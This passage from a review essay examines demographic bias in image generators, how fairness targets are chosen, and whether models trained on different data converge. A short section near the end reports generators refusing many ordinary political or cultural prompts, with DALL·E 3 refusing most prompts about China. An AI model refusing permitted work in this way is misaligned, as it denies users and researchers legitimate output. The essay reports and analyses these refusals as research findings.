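Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using 756 groups from real historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without an instruction to include diverse people. A face classifier then recorded which of seven racial groups appeared. Each picture scored a point for every racial group it correctly included or left out.

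DALL·E 3 got 64.9% of the racial groups right without the instruction and about 56.5% with it. Its pictures showed an average of 1.3 groups too many without the instruction and two or more too many with it. The first figure may be high partly because each face the classifier misread could add a group that wasn't in the picture. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts automatically. The gender results are less reliable because one row of figures is identical for the two generators to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

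Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the history on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt. This raised the score to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. However, they had also used Wikipedia to establish the correct answers for the test.

In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested image generators for too little diversity as well as too much. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open, while the other 40, such as "pope" and "samurai", are supposed to fix one of them. Recall is the share of the groups fitting the prompt that a generator shows, and precision is the share of the groups it shows that fit the prompt. A generator that draws every CEO as a Western man has perfect precision but low recall, because it shows only one of two genders and one of four racial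 groups. If it draws both male and female popes, its precision for gender falls to a half.

Eight of the nine generators had high precision, and most had low recall. The exception, Adobe Firefly, showed the widest range of people and most often made the kind of mistake Gemini made. It still had the highest overall score because recall was so low among the others. Too little diversity was therefore still the more common fault in mid-2025.

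The best results came from having Llama 3, a language model, decide for each prompt which attributes to vary. It completed a sentence about the gender and descent of a typical face several times, and the majority answer was added to the prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5. This method beat Firefly on both measures, but it lets a language model choose the proportions, and that model may be skewed too. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had language models invent workers in 41 occupations and compared them with American labour statistics. The models generally over-represented women, Hispanic workers and Asian workers, and under-represented white and Black workers.

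More recent tests of occupations mostly find too few women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with the American workforce in 20 occupations. The share of women was on average 27 percentage points too low in version 1.5, 31 in XL and 20 in version 3 Medium, so the title is a little harsh on the newest of them. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finland's workforce as its standard, shows how much two generators can differ:

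| Women's share of the occupation in Finland | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's output matches the Finnish workforce fairly closely. DALL·E 3 came from OpenAI, which had announced a fix for this problem three years earlier. This suggests that such an announcement is weak evidence of how a later system will behave.

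### What the proportions should be

These studies and companies all call some pictures skewed, but they measure the skew from different starting points:

| Target | Who used it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unfiltered dataset | OpenAI, for reweighting | Whether the web's proportions were any good |
| The world's population | OpenAI, in July 2022 | Whether firefighters should look like a cross-section of humanity |
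| A country's workforce | *Newer Is Not Fairer*, *The Digital Mirror* | Which country, and whether to repeat its patterns of exclusion |
| The historical record | Wan and colleagues | What to do where records are poor |
| An even spread of groups | Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, for open prompts | Which groups count |

A generator can't meet every standard of fairness at once. If women hold a fifth of the jobs in an occupation, it can't match that share and also show equal numbers of women and men. In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) accept this and score generators separately against an equal "should-be" world and the "as-is" world of statistics. A third score measures how well a generator follows instructions that go against a stereotype.

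Even equality depends on how the categories are drawn. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues use three age groups: under 40, 40 to 64, and 65 or over. If balance means equal shares of each, a third of the firefighters in generated images should be at least 65. DivBench sorts faces into African, East Asian, Indian and Western, but includes the prompt "sheikha", which has no obvious place among the four. It also fixes "president of the United States" as male because every president so far has been a man, although a user might want to illustrate a story about a future president. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is one of many valid ways to assign these attributes.

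Choosing a target does mean taking a position, but some pictures miss every plausible target. When women make up 3.2% of the people drawn in occupations that are gender-balanced in Finland, the share is wrong whether the target is Finnish statistics, the world's population or equality between the sexes. A critic who concluded that every target is as partial as every other would therefore go too far, and would have no grounds for preferring Ideogram to DALL·E 3 or for calling Gemini's soldiers a mistake.

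When targets conflict, a stated purpose can often determine which one to use. A publisher illustrating a textbook on the Second World War wants readers to learn who fought in it, so the historical record is the right standard and an even mix would mislead them. A fire service that wants more women to apply has a good reason to show more women than it employs, but the same pictures would be deceptive in a report on its current staff. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the purpose or show that the target doesn't serve it. The ImageNet team took a similar view when it let users of its balancing tool choose the proportions.

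The historical record comes closest to a neutral target because people's wishes don't change who was there, but a target based on it is only as accurate as the evidence. *Synthetic History* (2025) tests pictures of everyday activities in different periods. Reliable counts of who took part are scarce, so it uses a language model's estimates. The study sensibly treats these as coarse reference points, which can reveal a gross error, such as an army with the wrong demographics, but can't establish the exact share of women in a medieval market.

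Choosing a standard is harder for general-purpose products, because their makers can't know what each picture is for. Using the world's population is another universality claim, even if it seems the obvious choice for a product that anyone can use. A Finnish teacher who asks for "a nurse" may want someone her pupils would recognize, which a global average won't supply. The company could ask her what she wants, or tell her which default it applies and let her change it. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI at least named its target, though it gave no figures that users could check.

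A target proportion also describes a large collection of pictures, but a user usually sees only a few. In Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, the ideal is that repeated requests for "a successful person" together show a diverse set of people. If a group makes up 10% of the target and the generator matches it exactly, a user who receives four pictures of one person each will see nobody from that group $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. To show variety in every set of four, a company has to show small groups more often than any population figure would justify, and it should disclose that it does.

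Rebalancing can therefore correct a skew once someone has chosen a defensible target, but it does much less to correct a view tied to a social position. A generator could draw Dalit families in proportion to their share of India's population and still show them celebrating an upper-caste Diwali, like the one the Dalit academic criticized. Kiden and colleagues want members of a culture to judge the pictures of it, using a method that allows for disagreement among them, which a target share cannot record.

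## Whether models trained on different data come to agree

If each training dataset records a particular view, models trained on different datasets should differ wherever those views do. If the datasets come close to showing the world as it is for everyone, the models should grow more alike as they improve. Some computer scientists report that models do grow more alike, which makes this the most direct test of the critics' claim. But the results are hard to interpret. Two models can agree because both have captured something real or because both learned from the same websites. They can also differ because of their design, even if their data is the same.

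### The case for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different designs, tasks and data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are two kinds of shadow, and a good enough model could infer the real thing from either.

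"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models trained on different data to come to agree. Fewer solutions work for a model that must handle many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If this is right, differences between the web images that companies train on should matter less as models and datasets grow.

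They also cite direct evidence about datasets. Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. With a small connecting layer between the two parts, the combined network still performed well, so the two datasets had led to compatible ways of representing a picture.

### Counting shared neighbours

A model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures with similar lists are neighbours. Huh and colleagues compare models by counting the neighbours they have in common. If $N_k^a(i)$ and $N_k^b(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $i$ according to models $a$ and $b$, the score for that picture is

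$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

and the final score is the average over all pictures. Suppose a collection holds a church wedding, a Hindu wedding, a Shinto wedding, a church funeral and a red fox. For the church wedding, one model gives the other two weddings as the two nearest neighbours. The other model gives the Hindu wedding and the funeral, perhaps because of the church. They share one neighbour out of two, so the score is 0.5.

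The team applied this measure to 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weak ones did. It also compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

However, the best of these scores was only 0.16, on a scale where identical models would score 1. With ten neighbours per picture, 0.16 means the two models share between one and two of them. They would share about 0.1 of a neighbour by chance, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

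### What happens with more pictures

The size of the collection affects the score. If the only choices are a Hindu wedding and a red fox, almost any competent model will place the church wedding closer to the Hindu wedding. If the collection also includes a thousand more church weddings, one model might pick those with the same pose while another picks those with the same style of dress.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with larger collections. DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and OpenLlama, a language model, scored 0.135 on the original 1,024 pictures. On 15 million pictures from LAION-400M, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures tested. It held steady only when the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size. With that many neighbours, the measure mostly tests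 whether models separate broad kinds of thing, such as weddings and foxes.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models did much better, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 even in the larger collections. This result is more relevant to image datasets than the comparison with language is, and it favours universality. Different companies trained DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP on different pictures with different methods, yet the two models pick many of the same neighbours from among millions. Critics therefore can't claim that each dataset produces a wholly separate way of seeing.

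But the two datasets are not independent. Meta assembled DINOv2's training pictures by selecting web images that resembled existing collections, including ImageNet. Koepke and colleagues also regard broad agreement between models as "expected from overlapping internet data". Their test can't measure how much agreement would remain without the overlap.

Other researchers disagree about what the models share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared the models' similarity scores with scores for randomly matched inputs. Against that baseline, similarity in the overall arrangement of the data largely stopped rising with model size, but larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that the test used neighbourhoods so wide that they, too, captured only broad categories.

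*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for a wider convergence, in which models share the pattern of links between items across the whole collection but agree much less on exact distances. It measures this pattern with a tree that connects all the items using the shortest total length of links. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) weakens that evidence by showing that about 88% of the links that vision and language models share in such trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the older nearest-neighbour measure.

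### What two perfect models would share

The mathematics behind the hypothesis supports critics more than its name suggests. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealized world, a common type of training makes the similarity a model learns between two things equal to their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. Taylor and colleagues used the same measure to study aesthetic scores.

Suppose that 60% of the wedding pictures in one dataset show a white dress, compared with 3% of all its pictures. Leaving out the constant, the similarity of "wedding" and "white dress" is $\log(60/3)=\log 20$, or about 3.0. In another dataset, the shares are 10% and 2%, which gives $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Two models that each fit their own dataset perfectly would therefore learn different similarities for "wedding" and "white dress", and more training on the same data would not remove the difference.

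The proof avoids this problem by assuming that each observation corresponds to exactly one event and that every model learns from the same events. Crawlers that skip pictures without alt text and filters that remove pictures with low aesthetic scores break that assumption. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence on reality requires "sufficiently lossless and diverse" data. They also predict that larger models will reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which implies that a perfect model of a skewed dataset would be skewed. The hypothesis could be right about how models learn without implying that any existing dataset is universal.

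Two papers reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on the structure of whatever generates their data, but rejects the inference that they converge on a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models align, but rejects the Platonic explanation.

### Three CLIP models and 301 artworks

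In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) looked for differences between three models in judgments that depend on culture. He ran 301 mostly Western artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century through each model. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on the company's private dataset, OpenCLIP on LAION's English image-text pairs, and SigLIP on Google's WebLI.

For each question, he chose two opposing phrases, such as "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged", and subtracted the model's numbers for one from its numbers for the other. The result is a direction in the model's numerical space. An artwork's position along that direction shows which phrase the model places the artwork closer to.

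| Artworks closer to | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political engagement than neutrality | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Colonialism and exoticism than timeless beauty | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Bodies and faces than buildings and landscapes | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |

On another axis, all three models placed about 70% to 77% of the works closer to order and harmony than to domination. The models therefore agree in some respects, but the differences in the table look very large.

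The percentages probably exaggerate the differences between the models. They depend on where each model puts the midpoint between two phrases, and a small shift can move many works across it. OpenAI's CLIP placed 97.7% of the works nearer to brightness than to darkness, although the collection includes works by Rembrandt and La Tour, who are known for dark paintings. Two models could rank all 301 artworks in the same order from least to most political, yet one could put 4% of them on the political side and the other 59%.

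The rankings of particular works are better evidence. SigLIP gave its two highest political scores, 0.052 and 0.050, to African masks. OpenAI's CLIP gave such masks scores of about −0.028, as far below zero as some of its most political works were above it. A shift in the midpoint can't easily explain this difference. Boisnard has published his data, so anyone could calculate how well the models' full rankings agree.

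His explanations are less convincing. He suggests that SigLIP treats masks as political because Western captions for African art often discuss colonialism and resistance, but also that it places few works near colonialism because its data contains too little postcolonial criticism. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and he can't check either against WebLI's captions because Google hasn't released them.

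SigLIP also differs from the other two in its training method, so its unusual results may not come from its data. OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP share a design and a training method, so comparing them is fairer. They differ by 29 points on politics but by only 12 on colonialism and 8 on bodies. Even these two aren't independent, since LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose OpenCLIP's training images. Pouget and colleagues' comparison of training on English-only and worldwide data is better evidence that data alone can change what a model recognizes, though it didn't test political judgments.

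### Four generators and the idea of success

Generators from different companies can depict an abstract word in the same narrow way. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. They wrote 140 prompts, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person", and generated 50 images per prompt with each model, 28,000 in all.

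A vision-language model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in every picture. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and then calculated the effective number of situations for each value:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of pictures that show situation $c$. If half the pictures show an office and half show a stage, $N$ is 2. If 90% show the office, it falls to about 1.2.

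All four generators depicted "an adventurous person" almost always as a hiker in the mountains. About 62% of the pictures of successful people showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Across 21 values, the generators averaged 3.5 effective situations per value. Qwen-Image, which comes from a Chinese developer, had the narrowest range, with an average of 2.2.

The researchers used an earlier survey of 441 people in Britain and India to see how people picture the same values. The survey answers averaged 15.2 effective situations. For success, the answers included sports training and exams as well as careers, while about 70% of the generated pictures showed office work.

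The comparison overstates the gap. The survey asked each participant to list several typical situations, which encourages people not to repeat themselves, whereas each picture was generated independently from the same prompt. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues call the comparison an approximation. It is still hard to argue that the generators agree on the office because people everywhere picture success that way.

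The survey also complicates the critics' argument. Its answers varied more within each country than between Britain and India, so nationality is a poor guide to how someone pictures success. The image of an office worker in a suit may reflect what photographers can sell to businesses more than how British or American people picture success.

### Generators developed in China and the West

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared four Western generators with four Chinese ones. They gave all eight the same English prompts for a photorealistic portrait of a person, either with no emotion or with one of six emotions, and collected 56,000 faces. A face classifier then estimated gender, race and age. These are the shares for prompts without an emotion:

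| Generator | Developed in | Faces classed as female | Faces classed as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | the West | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Proteus | the West | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | the West | 17.2% | 13.9% |
| SANA | the West | 95.1% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | China | 82.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Image | China | 12.7% | 20.1% |
| Kolors | China | 46.2% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | China | 47.2% | 20.0% |

A generator's country of origin predicts little about the faces it produces. More than 80% of the faces from Proteus, SANA and the Chinese generator Kolors were classed as white, compared with about 11% of the world's population by the team's estimate. Hunyuan was the exception, with about 90% Asian faces. In six of the eight generators, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces.

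Wei and colleagues conclude that origin matters far less than the individual model, but their main calculation favours that conclusion. They average the four models in each group, then compare the difference between the two averages with the differences between individual models. Averaging hides disagreement, since two groups that each had one generator drawing only men and one drawing only women would have identical averages. A fairer calculation would compare every Western generator with every Chinese one. The table supports a more modest conclusion, because the generators within each group vary too much for four to reveal a moderate effect of country.

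The faces also show why agreement between models isn't evidence that what they agree on is universal. A Chinese generator that draws mostly white people matches neither China's population nor the world's, so if it agrees with a Western generator on this, the two are not converging on reality. The team suspects that the cause is web data that overrepresents rich Western countries, but outsiders haven't audited the Chinese models' data closely enough to confirm it. Hunyuan's results show that the shared default isn't inevitable, but not whether its data or some later adjustment made the difference.

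### Language and refusals

The language of the prompt can change a picture even when the model and its training data stay the same. When Wei and colleagues wrote the prompt in Chinese, the share of women in Kolors's portraits fell from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt didn't mention gender. The other three Chinese generators showed no such change. How Chinese prompts affected the race of the people shown is unclear, because the paper's main text and supplement conflict.

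A single dataset may therefore lead to different defaults in different languages, presumably because Chinese and English captions accompany different pictures. The difference could also come from how a model converts Chinese text into numbers. A comparison using only English prompts would miss either effect.

Refusals are a separate matter from training data, because a company can block a prompt whatever its model has learned. Urman and colleagues found that Google's Imagen refused none of their political prompts in simplified Chinese, while DALL·E 3 refused 72% of those about China, even after up to 25 attempts per prompt. DALL·E 3 also refused 66% of those about Taiwan, 52% about Ukraine and 50% about Russia, but less than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

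*RusCode* (2025), a test of Russian culture, had the same problem with Midjourney, which accepted only 974 of the 1,250 prompts, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. A blocked prompt produces no picture to judge, and the blocked subjects are unlikely to be a random selection. Since OpenAI and Midjourney are American companies, researchers who want to isolate the effect of Chinese censorship would have to count refusals by American generators as well as Chinese ones.

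The SeFi Team filtered politically sensitive images out of its training data, which changed what its model could learn. That model might accept a political prompt but draw the subject badly. DALL·E 3, by contrast, may have learned to draw a subject that OpenAI doesn't let it show.

### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

The evidence from neighbour scores mostly doesn't conflict with the evidence from default images, because they measure different things. The neighbour score shows how a model arranges pictures that researchers give it, while a default image depends on how often the training data paired a word with each kind of picture. Two generators could arrange church, Hindu and Shinto weddings identically. If church weddings made up 90% of the wedding pictures in one training dataset and 30% in the other, the generators would still draw different weddings.

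Generators can also differ in style while repeating the same scene. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that pictures for one prompt usually vary more between generators than between repeated runs of the same generator. The four sets of mountain hikers could likewise differ in lighting and composition. Some differences are in content as well as style. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that one generator added flames when given prompts about strong emotions, while another did not.

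The results for marriage are mixed as well. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows that GPT Image 2 repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts, while another generator depicted marriage differently. For "freedom", GPT Image 2 repeatedly drew open arms or released birds. Huh and colleagues had used belief in freedom of speech as an example of something a sentence can express but a picture may not. A generator still has to draw something, so it relies on a convention, and viewers from different places are most likely to disagree about conventions.

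When different generators depict a culture in similar ways, they may be repeating the same stereotype. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) compared GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana. All three depicted Western countries with more political symbols and Eastern countries with more cultural ones, though to different degrees. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), by contrast, users found that the faults in pictures of East Asian women varied by generator. DALL·E made the women look most Western, Stable Diffusion sexualized them most, and Midjourney often misused cultural symbols.

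Agreement between models is therefore the strongest evidence that a depiction is universal when the subject is something like a red fox, which people in most places would recognize and name in the same way. It is much weaker evidence when the subject is a home or a successful person, because the models that agree on those subjects probably learned from many of the same websites.

None of these studies trained matching models on datasets with no common sources. A stronger test would be to train one generator only on pictures from Japanese websites and an identical one only on pictures from Brazilian websites, with all captions in the same style and language. If the two still produced similar homes and weddings, critics would have to explain why the origin of the pictures mattered so little. If they produced similar foxes but different homes, the difference would have to come from the pictures,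 since everything else was the same.
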